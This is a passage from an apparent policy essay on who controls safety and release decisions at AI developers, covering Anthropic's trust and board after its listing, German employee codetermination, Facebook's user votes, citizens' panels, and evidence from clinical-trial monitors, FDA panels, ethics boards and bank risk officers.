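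*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. It can in these special cases, but to stop an ordinary release the trustees would have to work through the directors. NDTV Profit notes that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves.

### What happens if the trustees and founders disagree

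If Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees thought too dangerous, stopping him would take four votes on a full board of seven. The trustees elect three directors directly and nominate a fourth. However, Head Topics reports in *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* (2026) that nobody can appoint or remove the fourth without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which it expects the founders to control. The founders' votes decide the other three seats.

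If the fourth director agrees with the trustees, the board can block the release by four votes to three, and could dismiss Amodei by the same margin. The founders could not remove the trust's directors, because the Class F share gives them no power over those seats. If the fourth director agrees with Amodei, the release goes ahead. The trustees could try to replace that director, but the committee could refuse. So in a serious dispute, the trust can count on only three of its four seats.

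A stock exchange exemption makes this more important. Nasdaq normally expects the committee that nominates directors to be independent, but it exempts "controlled" companies, where one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, and the company plans to use the exemption for its nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL.com. The trust's power over the board thus allows Anthropic to put a founder on the committee that can limit the trust's power. The company says that its audit and compensation committees are entirely independent, as are most of its directors.

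Defenders could reply that a director whom both the trustees and the founders accept is a sensible person to settle disputes between them, and would reassure investors who fear that a few outsiders might wreck a company worth more than $1 trillion. This is a fair argument for a compromise, but the compromise is weaker than a board on which disinterested trustees choose the majority.

### Dissolving the trust, or taking it to court

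The shareholders' power to overrule the trustees, as it stood in 2023, ended with the listing. In May 2026 Fried and Reiter, who distrust guardians whom investors cannot dismiss, could still cite a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of investors dissolve the trust. According to NPR, dissolving it now takes the consent of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights, so outside investors can no longer do it alone.

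This change makes the trust safer from investors, who might have used the old rule to protect their money. But the founders still share the power to dissolve the trust, and two of them run the company that the trustees are meant to check. Because the founders must be unanimous, a single founder who sided with the trustees could block the dissolution.

Tallarita worries that the founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over whether to spend a few more months on testing. Thezvi also expects that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' help. Anthropic has created another share class, Class E, which gives employees other than the founders a vote on certain matters. Business Standard reported in September that the company planned these votes as tie-breakers.

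The employees have strong financial reasons to prefer an early release. NPR puts their combined holdings at about $232 billion, and employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens the incentive but would still leave each of them with about $4 billion or more. Thezvi adds that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes are therefore those who have given up the most money, though a fall in the share price would still leave less for the causes they chose.

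Investors who think the trustees are breaking the trust's own rules can sue only if they, alone or as a group, have held at least 10 per cent of the voting power of the agreement's "Non-Trust Voting Shares" for a year. They must keep that much until the case ends. The count excludes the founders' Class F share. At the listing price, 10 per cent of all Anthropic's shares would have cost about $110 billion. The required stake would cost less, because non-voting shares do not count, but still tens of billions of dollars. Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion of Anthropic shares, but thezvi reports that both receive a non-voting class. People who first bought shares at the listing cannot meet the one-year condition before November 2027.

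By comparison, an investor with $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit with the public purpose. The 10 per cent rule does not remove that right, because it covers only the trust agreement. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founder share can also enforce the agreement. Members of the public cannot enforce it, although the trust exists for humanity's benefit. In practice, enforcement depends mainly on the trustees, the company and the founders. If the founders wanted the trustees to be passive, investors would find it very hard to object in court.

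Outsiders can now read the terms of the trust agreement and Anthropic's charter, because the company filed both with the prospectus for its listing. This resolves one of Stein-Perlman's complaints.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. The trustees now choose their own successors, and Anthropic says they consult the company when they do. The 2023 terms required them to consider the views of Anthropic's directors and chief executive.

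Critics object that the founders helped select their own overseers. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Frazier called choosing five people to make such important decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Morley and colleagues compare the way trustees choose their successors to the practice at hospitals, where directors do the same. The founders' influence should fade as the original trustees leave, and by Kingston's count in 2026, only Shah remained of the first five.

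New trustees serve one-year terms so that the others can regularly reconsider their appointments. This helps the trustees drop someone who does no work, but it could also let the majority drop someone who keeps objecting. Kingston counted only three trustees in a body designed for five, so if a simple majority decides on renewal, two people could remove the third.

The three trustees Kingston assessed were Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Kingston thought they were well equipped to deal with foreign policy and economic disruption, but less equipped to deal with the danger that people lose control of an AI system, though Bernanke has endorsed a book that warns of this danger. Matheny and Christiano, the two with the clearest background in AI safety, had left. In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the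 OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls Anthropic's main rival. Thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety.

This matters less if the trustees only choose directors, since a trustee can recognise a careful director without understanding how researchers test a model for deception. The directors they are known to have chosen include Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, Kreps, and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix. None of the three became known for work on AI safety. It matters more in the special cases that need the trustees' approval, because they must then judge how much danger Anthropic's model adds to that of the models rivals have already released. They can ask for an outside review of a risk report, which would help if the reviewers were independent of the executives who wrote it.

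### Agreement so far

After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and had to take him back, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told them it could not. Amodei told TIME that Anthropic's checks and balances made such a crisis much less likely. TIME described Anthropic as closer to a traditional company, with a board accountable to shareholders as well as to a mission. Investors found that reassuring, but it is much the same point that Stein-Perlman raised as an objection, since a trust that can't upset shareholders may not be able to protect anyone else from them.

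Israel defended the structure by arguing that selling the best model first brings a clear economic advantage, while more time for testing makes the company surer that the model is safe. The founders did not want commercial pressure to push them into a launch they had doubts about. The Mythos delay fits this account, but Gadinis attributes it partly to the trust and the founders wanting the same thing at a time when they felt ahead of their competitors. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor who studies technology policy, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

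On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. Eleven days later the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Founders who hold most of the votes can evidently choose caution soon after selling shares to the public, which many critics of the listing did not expect. The trustees' power remains untested, because Amodei supported the pause.

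## The case for boards elected by employees or the public

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. Neither the people who build its models nor the people a model might harm can vote for the trustees. Supporters of elected boards would let employees, the public or both choose at least some of a company's directors.

The political scientist Robert Dahl made the classic argument for letting employees elect boards in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985). He argued that if democracy is the right way to govern a state, it is also the right way to govern a company, because managers, like governments, make rules that other people have to obey. Workers can quit, but residents can also leave a town, and they still get to vote in its elections. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compared many American employers to dictatorships because their workers have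 no part in making the rules they live under. In *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras proposed that investors elect one chamber of a company's government and employees the other, with decisions needing a majority in both. If releasing a dangerous model required both majorities, the employees' chamber could block the release.

These arguments concern managers' power over workers, but a dangerous AI model would mostly harm people outside the company. An engineer who votes to release it puts those people at risk just as a shareholder does. The better argument for giving employees a vote on safety is what they know. Boeing's engineers had concerns about the 737 MAX that never reached the directors, and a director elected by the engineers would probably have heard them.

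The argument for letting the public elect boards is that the public bears the risk. *Alignment Assemblies*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that runs public consultations on AI, points out that a small percentage of the people likely to be affected now decide when to release models and how much risk is appropriate.

### How German employees share control

Germany requires large companies to give employees seats on the board, a system called codetermination. German public companies have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives, sets their pay, and takes part in major decisions such as large investments. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with more than 500 employees, and half of it at companies with more than 2,000. Companies whose aims are mainly scientific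 or charitable are exempt, so the rule might not cover a nonprofit AI laboratory. The software company SAP, which has more than 110,000 employees, has employee representatives on its supervisory board.

The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) sets the rules for the largest companies. A company with up to 10,000 employees normally has twelve supervisory board members, six for shareholders and six for employees. Four of the employees' six work for the company, including one from its senior staff, and the other two represent trade unions. Companies may not penalise employee directors at work for what they do on the board. Employees can remove one of their directors early, but only with three-quarters of the votes.

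Shareholders still win a deadlock. The board needs a two-thirds majority to elect its chair, and if it can't reach one, the shareholders' representatives alone choose the chair. When a vote ends in a tie, the board votes again, and if that vote is also tied, the chair gets an extra vote.

Suppose a German AI developer's supervisory board splits six to six over releasing a model, with all the employees' representatives against it. After a second tie the chair votes again, and the model is released by seven votes to six. The employees' side can't prevent this by staying away, because half the members are enough for a valid decision, so they have to win over one of the shareholders' representatives. The supervisory board would vote on a release only if the company's rules required its consent. German companies often require it for investments above a certain size, and an AI developer could do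 the same for models above a certain level of danger.

Employees have slightly more influence over who runs the company. The board first needs a two-thirds majority to appoint or dismiss an executive. If the vote falls short, a committee with two members from each side has a month to propose a solution. After that a simple majority is enough, and the chair can again break a tie. Employees can therefore delay the dismissal of a cautious chief executive and make the shareholders explain it, but they can't prevent it.

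### What employee directors changed in Germany

Economists have good evidence on how employee directors affect a company's wages and investment. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2019), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining studied a change in German law. Until 1994, even small German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board. A reform abolished this rule for companies incorporated from 10 August 1994, unless they grew beyond 500 employees, but older companies had to keep their employee directors.

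The cutoff came from a last-minute deal between political parties, so founders had little chance to plan around it, and Jäger and colleagues found no sign that founders had delayed incorporating to avoid the rule. Companies on either side of the date should therefore have been similar except for their boards. The main comparison covered companies founded within two years of the cutoff, and the researchers used limited liability companies, whose rules did not change, to check for other trends. Among small listed companies, employees held 29 per cent of board seats at those founded before the cutoff and about 3 per cent at those founded after it, which confirmed that the reform had changed boards.

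Employee directors had no detectable effect on wages. After allowing for differences between workers, Jäger and colleagues ruled out a wage gain of more than about 4 per cent in their main comparison. Employees' share of the value companies produced did not rise either. If anything, companies with employee directors owned more buildings and equipment, and their output per worker was 2 to 8 per cent higher. They survived about as long as other companies.

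These results count against the 1979 prediction by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling that workers with power over companies would use up the assets for their own benefit and drive investors away. Jäger and Schoefer (2026) report in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* that reforms in Finland and France had similarly mild effects. Finnish companies that had to offer employees representation from 1991 paid slightly higher wages and became more productive.

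None of this evidence measures safety. Jäger and colleagues studied pay, investment, output and company survival, but did not count accidents, defective products or launches delayed by a board. They also compared boards where employees elected a third of the members with boards where they elected none, mostly at companies with fewer than 500 employees. AI developers are far larger and need tens of billions of dollars from investors, who might react differently if employees held half the seats.

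The findings also suggest that a few employee directors would probably not change much. Jäger and Schoefer think the effects were small partly because shareholders can almost always outvote employees, and partly because many European workplaces already consult their staff informally. Votes on German supervisory boards are often unanimous, perhaps because the two sides settle their differences beforehand, or because the employees give way because they would lose. For AI safety, employee directors may matter more for what the board learns than for how it votes. They have the same standing as the shareholders' representatives and full rights to information, so a chief executive would find it harder to control what the board knows.

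### A German-style company for AI developers

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a Brooklyn Law Review note, Carter (2026) proposes a new kind of Delaware company called an Artificial Intelligence Corporation. Carter argues that OpenAI's 2023 crisis exposed three faults in existing companies: boards can't hold managers to account, developers depend on a few large investors, and nobody can enforce safety promises against commercial pressure. Carter thinks Anthropic's trust does not solve these problems, because the company adopted it voluntarily.

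The proposal adapts Germany's two-board system. A management board would run the company and a technical oversight board would supervise it, with the law setting out the powers of each. AI systems would also have to pass "gates" during development. Because these duties would be in a statute, a developer could not drop them by rewriting its own policy, as it can with a safety framework.

Separating the boards would not by itself give employees a vote. Germany does both, but a technical oversight board could instead consist of outside experts, which would make it closer to an expert panel with legal powers. Experts could lose touch with the company's daily work, while elected employees would know it well but might fear for their colleagues' jobs. Delaware would also have to pass the law, and a developer that disliked it could incorporate in a state without such a law.

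### Facebook's votes on its own rules

Facebook let its users vote on its rules three times between 2009 and 2012. The votes covered its contract with users and, later, its policy on their data. A result was binding only if more than 30 per cent of active users took part.

| Vote | Votes cast | Users | Turnout | Votes needed to bind | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | More than 600,000 | 200 million | About 0.3% | 60 million | Adopted the new rules, which voters supported |
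| June 2012 | 342,632 | 900 million | 0.04% | 270 million | Went ahead despite the result |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | Over 1 billion | Under 0.07% | About 300 million | Adopted changes that 88% of voters opposed |

ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported after the first vote that the company would consider lowering the turnout threshold. The threshold was still 30 per cent at the second vote. The turnout that Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) reported for that vote was the lowest of the three. The German broadcaster DW put the number of votes needed in December 2012 at around 300 million, about 450 times as many as Facebook received. The changes the company then adopted also ended the votes.

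Facebook tried to attract voters by sending emails and putting notices in users' news feeds during the seven days of the last vote, according to Schrage (2012) in *Our Site Governance Vote*. The low turnout is still only weak evidence that users didn't care, because they had little reason to vote when the result was almost certain not to count. IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that researchers had called the first vote "democracy theatre".

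A lower threshold would have let a small minority decide for everyone else. In December 2012, 589,141 people, about one user in 1,700, voted to keep the old rules, and nobody could have known whether the rest agreed. With so few people voting, a campaign group or a rival company could also swing the result. An AI developer that let users vote on a release would face the same choice between a vote that is never binding and one that a small group can control.

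OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026 over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She compared OpenAI with Facebook, which had promised users strong data protection and then weakened it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. She proposed independent boards with binding authority over the use of people's conversations in advertising, and cited German codetermination as a partial precedent, according to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*.

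### Citizens' panels on AI

AI companies have mostly consulted small groups of people instead of holding open votes. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped draft a constitution, a list of principles for how a model should behave, and Anthropic then trained a model on it. The political theorist Hélène Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles.

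Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude models. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from Claude and a few outside experts. Landemore objects that the company had shown public input could improve a model and then didn't use it.

OpenAI has adopted some of what the public told it. In 2023 it gave grants to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of collecting public opinion. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide on how models should behave. Most of their views matched the company's own rules, and where they differed, OpenAI decided which rules to change and changed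 some of them.

Meta has used a more demanding method. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in the company's virtual reality products. In November 2025 Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and other companies sponsored a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes how the 503 participants, from the United States and India, received briefing materials that outside groups had checked for balance, then discussed the questions in small groups and questioned experts. They were happy to let agents handle low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones, unless the user had to approve the final action.

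The sponsors did not promise to follow these conclusions, which Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes as "considered feedback". The participants discussed how agents should behave, but not safety decisions such as whether a company should release a particular model. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland made 20 proposals for responsible AI in November 2025. This assembly was independent of the companies but had no power over them.

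The public may not always want more caution. In international surveys, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* found that 28 per cent of participants thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. About 58 per cent thought AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives. Voters with these views might elect directors who favour fast releases.

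### Employees with shares

Employees may want speed too, because many of them own part of the company. In the earlier hypothetical example, an early release would earn shareholders $15 billion on average, and $3 billion of that would go to employees if they owned a fifth of the company. Making them keep their shares for longer wouldn't solve this, because the $15 billion already accounts for the chance that a disaster wipes out the company.

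Staff may also put their loyalty to a chief executive first. According to Gadinis (2026), more than 700 OpenAI employees revolted when the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. This doesn't show how they would have voted on a particular model, since many things besides safety were at stake.

Equal votes would somewhat reduce the influence of employees' shareholdings. In German elections for employee board seats, each employee has an equal vote and casts it in secret, so a junior researcher with few shares has as much say as an early employee worth millions, and managers can't tell who voted for whom. A company could also bar candidates for the employee seats from owning its shares. Voters would have the same interests as before, but directors without shares would find it easier to support a delay.

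Some reformers would start with a smaller step than board seats. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes worker-run committees at OpenAI and Anthropic, with more say over decisions that managers usually make alone. Germany has similar bodies called works councils, which employees can elect at any workplace with at least five staff. These councils share decisions on matters such as working hours and have rights over safety at work. An AI company could give an elected committee similar rights over the safety of its models, such as the right to see every test result and report directly to the board.

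### Secret evidence and voters in other countries

If a dangerous model's test results were shown to voters or shareholders, attackers could read them too. Electing directors avoids part of this problem, because only the directors need to read the evidence. But voters would then find it hard to judge their directors. If a director approved a release and nothing went wrong, the public could not tell whether the director had judged well or been lucky.

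Randomly selected panels deal better with low turnout. If organisers choose people at random, 1,000 of them are enough to estimate the opinion of a whole population, whatever its size. For a question that splits people evenly, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way

The 668,872 Facebook users who voted chose to take part, so even that many votes are weak evidence of what the other billion users wanted. Real panels aren't the random samples the formula assumes, because some people decline the invitation and those who accept may be more interested in the subject. But panel members can study a question for days, which few voters would do.

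Citizens' panels are too slow for some decisions and would create security risks in others. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that an assembly is well suited to saying how much risk a society will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether an institution stayed within its limits. Specialists should investigate technical incidents, because this takes expert knowledge and speed, and the details could be dangerous to share. Officials should handle emergencies, within limits that an assembly has set beforehand. In a company, a panel could set the thresholds once a year and check past releases against them, while staff and directors applied them to each new model.

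A company's AI can also harm people in other countries who have no vote. German law gives a vote to a company's workers in Germany but not necessarily to those in other countries. A shareholder in the travel company TUI challenged this rule, but the European Union's highest court upheld it in 2017. The public consultations have had similar gaps. Anthropic's 2023 experiment involved only Americans, and the 2025 forum covered two countries.

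Landemore proposes a worldwide process with three stages. AI systems would first interview huge numbers of people and draft a short statement of what they want from the technology and what it should never do. Smaller groups would then discuss the draft online, and national assemblies and a global assembly could amend or replace it. The result would not be legally binding, but governments and campaigners could use it to shame companies that ignored it. Landemore acknowledges that the people who answer may not represent humanity and that the AI systems summarising their views have biases. The first draft would also take months, and a company might release another model in that time.

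### Reserved seats and panels with power

In the United States, several bills in the Senate would reserve board seats for employees. The Reward Work Act would let employees elect a third of the directors at larger companies, and the Accountable Capitalism Act would let them elect 40 per cent, according to Jäger and colleagues. On a board of seven, employees would need three seats to reach 40 per cent, and they could then stop a release whenever one other director agreed with them.

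A developer could let employees and the public choose directors without waiting for Congress. It could give one share like Anthropic's Class T, which elects directors, to an employee association and another to a citizens' panel. The panel would interview candidates and choose a director. The public would then have a representative with access to the company's secrets, without an election among a billion people. The company would also need to make these rights hard to revoke, since investors or founders with enough votes might later change the charter.

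Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes that a randomly selected council of citizens choose a small set of constitutions for AI models. A company would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. This outside pressure would depend on how much developers wanted the government's business, and the people choosing the rules would all come from one country.

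## Whether expertise makes safety decisions better

Few employees or citizens could tell from a test report whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Supporters of expert panels conclude that experts should decide, because people who understand a danger should make fewer mistakes about it. Others reply that sensible people with good advice do nearly as well, and that experts have their own blind spots. Medicine and banking have used experts in several ways, so there is some evidence on both claims.

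### Skill and independence in a majority vote

Suppose a group has to vote on whether a model is dangerous, and that the question has a right answer. Five experts vote, each of whom is right 70 per cent of the time, and one expert's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are right:

(10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²) + (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The 10 is the number of ways to pick which three experts are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick which four are. The same calculation for eleven generalists, each right 60 per cent of the time, gives a 75 per cent chance that the majority is right. That is lower than for the five experts together but higher than for any one expert alone.

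If the company's staff write one briefing for the whole group, and it misleads everybody into the wrong answer a fifth of the time but the group otherwise does as well as before, the group's accuracy falls to four-fifths of what it was.

| Who votes | Each member is right | Majority is right, with independent mistakes | Majority is right, with the shared briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five experts | 70% | 84% | 67% |
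| Eleven generalists | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Five generalists | 60% | 68% | 55% |

Five experts who rely on the briefing do worse than eleven generalists with their own sources, and no better than five such generalists. Recruiting more experts can't solve this, since even a thousand would be right at most 80 per cent of the time, but better information can. If the briefing misled the group only a tenth of the time, the five experts would be right 75 per cent of the time. Getting the same improvement from skill alone would require experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time. Independent information therefore matters as much as skill. Boeing's directors would have gained little from more aviation experts if all of them had relied on what the chief executive told them about the 737 MAX.

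Majority voting also makes mistakes more likely when each member is usually wrong. If five people are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right only 32 per cent of the time. The calculation applies only to questions of fact, not to value judgements such as how many deaths are worth risking.

### Committees that monitor clinical trials

Doctors who run a clinical trial often hope that the new treatment works, so large trials usually have a separate committee that checks the results during the trial. Under the protocol of an antibiotic trial, *Ceftolozane-tazobactam versus meropenem for definitive treatment of bloodstream infection*, only this committee can see how each group of patients is doing, and the investigators learn nothing about the interim results unless it recommends changing or stopping the trial. A company's expert panel, unlike this committee, usually knows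 less than the people it checks.

A trial of treatments for severe lung failure shows how such a committee decides. It compared low-pressure ventilation with a method that used higher pressure to reopen collapsed parts of the lungs. *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* describes a committee made up of an epidemiologist, an intensive-care doctor and a statistician. Another independent statistician sent them the results after 172 deaths and again after 344, about one-third and two-thirds of the number planned. The committee looked for proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the higher-pressure method was harmful, which the plan defined as a rise in deaths within 28 days so large that chance alone would produce it less than one time in 100.

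The trial ran to its end with 1,010 patients. In the final results, published in 2017, 55.3 per cent of patients on the high-pressure method had died within 28 days, against 49.3 per cent of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in 100, so even the complete data did not meet the committee's one-in-100 standard for stopping. A looser standard might have ended the trial earlier and saved lives, but it would also have ended more trials of good treatments after an unlucky run of deaths. The committee's members had the expertise to apply the rule, but the choice of one in 100 was partly a judgement about whether it is worse to stop a trial too late or too early.

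Other trials make that choice differently. *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, the protocol for a trial of emergency treatment for cardiac arrest, set a much stricter threshold for evidence of harm, at one chance in 2,000. According to *Improving outcomes in adult patients who self-harm*, the committee for a trial of psychological help for people who self-harm had no fixed threshold. Its three members were a statistician, a mental health practitioner and a representative of people who use such services.

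Monitoring committees have also caught mistakes that most specialists were making. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors the drugs encainide and flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. In 1989 the monitoring board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended stopping both drugs early. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients who took them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs did control the heartbeat, as cardiologists believed, but this did not save lives as they had expected. Tests of AI models are also indirect measures of safety, so a developer's experts could correctly find that a model refuses dangerous requests in the laboratory and still be wrong that it will be safe in use.

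Most of these committees only advise. In the cardiac arrest trial, the lead researcher had the final say on stopping. A Dutch cancer trial had a stronger rule, described in *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*. The trial's steering committee made the decision but had to tell the ethics committee if it rejected any of the monitoring committee's advice. An AI developer could likewise promise to tell a regulator or its trustees whenever it overruled its safety panel.

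Developers could also copy the independent statistician and the preset thresholds. But a monitoring committee compares deaths in two groups of patients, and a model that helps someone start an epidemic has no comparison group. Once deaths appeared in the data, it would be too late to stop the release. Comparing groups works better for frequent, smaller harms such as fraud or bad medical advice. A company could release a model to some users first, let outsiders compare those users' complaints with those of other users, and stop if the difference passed a set limit.

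### Drug approval panels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a drug. It can first ask a panel of outside experts to vote in public, but it doesn't have to follow the vote. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) studied all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug panels from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88 per cent of the votes that could be compared.

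The direction of the disagreements depends on when one looks. The table covers votes on new drugs, and its later column leaves out eight votes that the panels replaced with new ones.

| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel in favour, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Panel against, FDA did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements where the FDA was stricter than the panel | 22 | 5 |
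| Disagreements where the FDA was more lenient | 8 | 20 |

After a year, the FDA was the stricter side in about three-quarters of the disagreements. RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* reports that an earlier study of 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 found the same proportion but a higher rate of disagreement, at 22 per cent. Over a longer period the pattern reverses, because the FDA approved many drugs years after a panel had voted against them, often once new evidence had appeared. Among the drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one.

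Most of the drugs that a panel voted against had still not won approval by November 2022, but the FDA had approved a large minority of them. It rarely consulted the panel again before approving one of these drugs, so the panel usually could not say whether its objection had been met. In the eight cases where a panel did vote a second time, it always voted in favour, reversing itself in six, and the FDA approved all eight drugs.

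High agreement between the FDA and its panels doesn't prove that the panels improved its decisions. Daval and colleagues point out that the experts may have persuaded the FDA or may simply have predicted its decisions. The FDA also had some room to arrange panels to get the answers it wanted, since half of the panel members between 2017 and 2021 were temporary. But *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that the temporary members' recommendations matched the agency's actions 87.5 per cent of the time and the permanent members' 80.7 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. None of these studies checked whether patients did better when the FDA followed its panels.

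The FDA has also been consulting its drug panels less often, with 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In the best-known dispute, it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a panel voted almost unanimously against it, and the controversy damaged the agency's reputation. An AI developer that could choose when to consult its panel could also avoid embarrassment by not asking.

Drug panels and AI safety panels differ most in the evidence they see and the effect of a delay. A drug panel usually sees controlled trials in people who have the disease, and the company has to produce them because it can't sell the drug without approval. An AI safety panel sees tests that may miss what the model can do, and in most cases the developer can release the model whatever the panel thinks. A wait of 700 days would outlast the commercial life of most AI models. Developers would therefore resist a panel's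 call for delay much harder than drug companies do, unless the panel could say exactly which new safeguard or test would change its mind.

### Research-ethics boards

Universities and hospitals have boards that must approve research on people before it begins. Under US federal rules, an institution's managers may stop a study that its board has approved, but may not go ahead with one the board has refused. Each board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and somebody with no other connection to the institution.

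There is little evidence that research ethics boards protect people. Abbott and Grady reviewed 43 studies of American boards in 2011 and found that boards often treated similar research differently. None of the studies measured whether the boards made research safer. The boards may still prevent harm, since researchers may drop dangerous plans before submitting them, and nobody counts the injuries that were avoided.

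Expert review can fail when companies choose their own reviewers. In 2009, undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, invented a medical company and a risky study of a nonexistent surgical gel. They sent the study to three boards that reviewed research for a fee. Two refused it and one approved it. A real company could have used the approval and ignored the refusals. AI developers could do the same if they could choose among competing panels. Preventing this would require either a single panel for the whole industry or a rule that developers disclose every refusal.

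Ethics boards also deal with a simpler moral problem than the one AI safety raises, because they can check that volunteers understand the risks and are free to refuse them. The people an AI-assisted epidemic would kill have no chance to refuse, so a consent form could not make the risk acceptable.

### Risk officers and expert directors in banks

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 tested how banks had managed a danger that many of them had underestimated. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) opens with a quotation from Ben Bernanke, then head of the US central bank and now one of Anthropic's trustees. He said that senior managers at some firms had not realised how many risky mortgages they were exposed to.

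Ellul and Yerramilli scored the strength of risk management at 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets. Four of the six items concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned the board's risk committee, which scored higher if an independent member had financial experience and if it met more often than average.

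Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and did better during it. The main measure was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days. A rise of one standard deviation in the score, roughly the typical difference between banks, went with 10.64 per cent less tail risk in the crisis. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the figure was between 5.4 and 13.2 per cent, depending on the method. The average fall on those days was 4.7 per cent, so a stronger risk department went with a fall that was smaller by:

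5.4% × 4.7% ≈ 0.25 percentage points, up to 13.2% × 4.7% ≈ 0.62 percentage points

This reduction is useful but modest. Its cause is uncertain, because a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous investments. Banks that lost heavily in the Russian crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their controls more than others afterwards, which suggests that a bank's habits are hard to change. To account for these lasting differences, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in different years, and the link remained. They think that strong controls reduce risk, but that changes in a bank's appetite for risk probably explain some of the result.

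Expert directors seem to have made banks less safe. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it. An earlier version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covered between 193 and 322 institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, all with assets above $1 billion. It defined experts as people who worked in finance, held a finance job in another kind of company, taught a subject such as accounting or economics, or invested professionally. About a quarter of the institutions had no expert among their independent directors. Larger banks with more experts tended to have thinner capital cushions to absorb losses.

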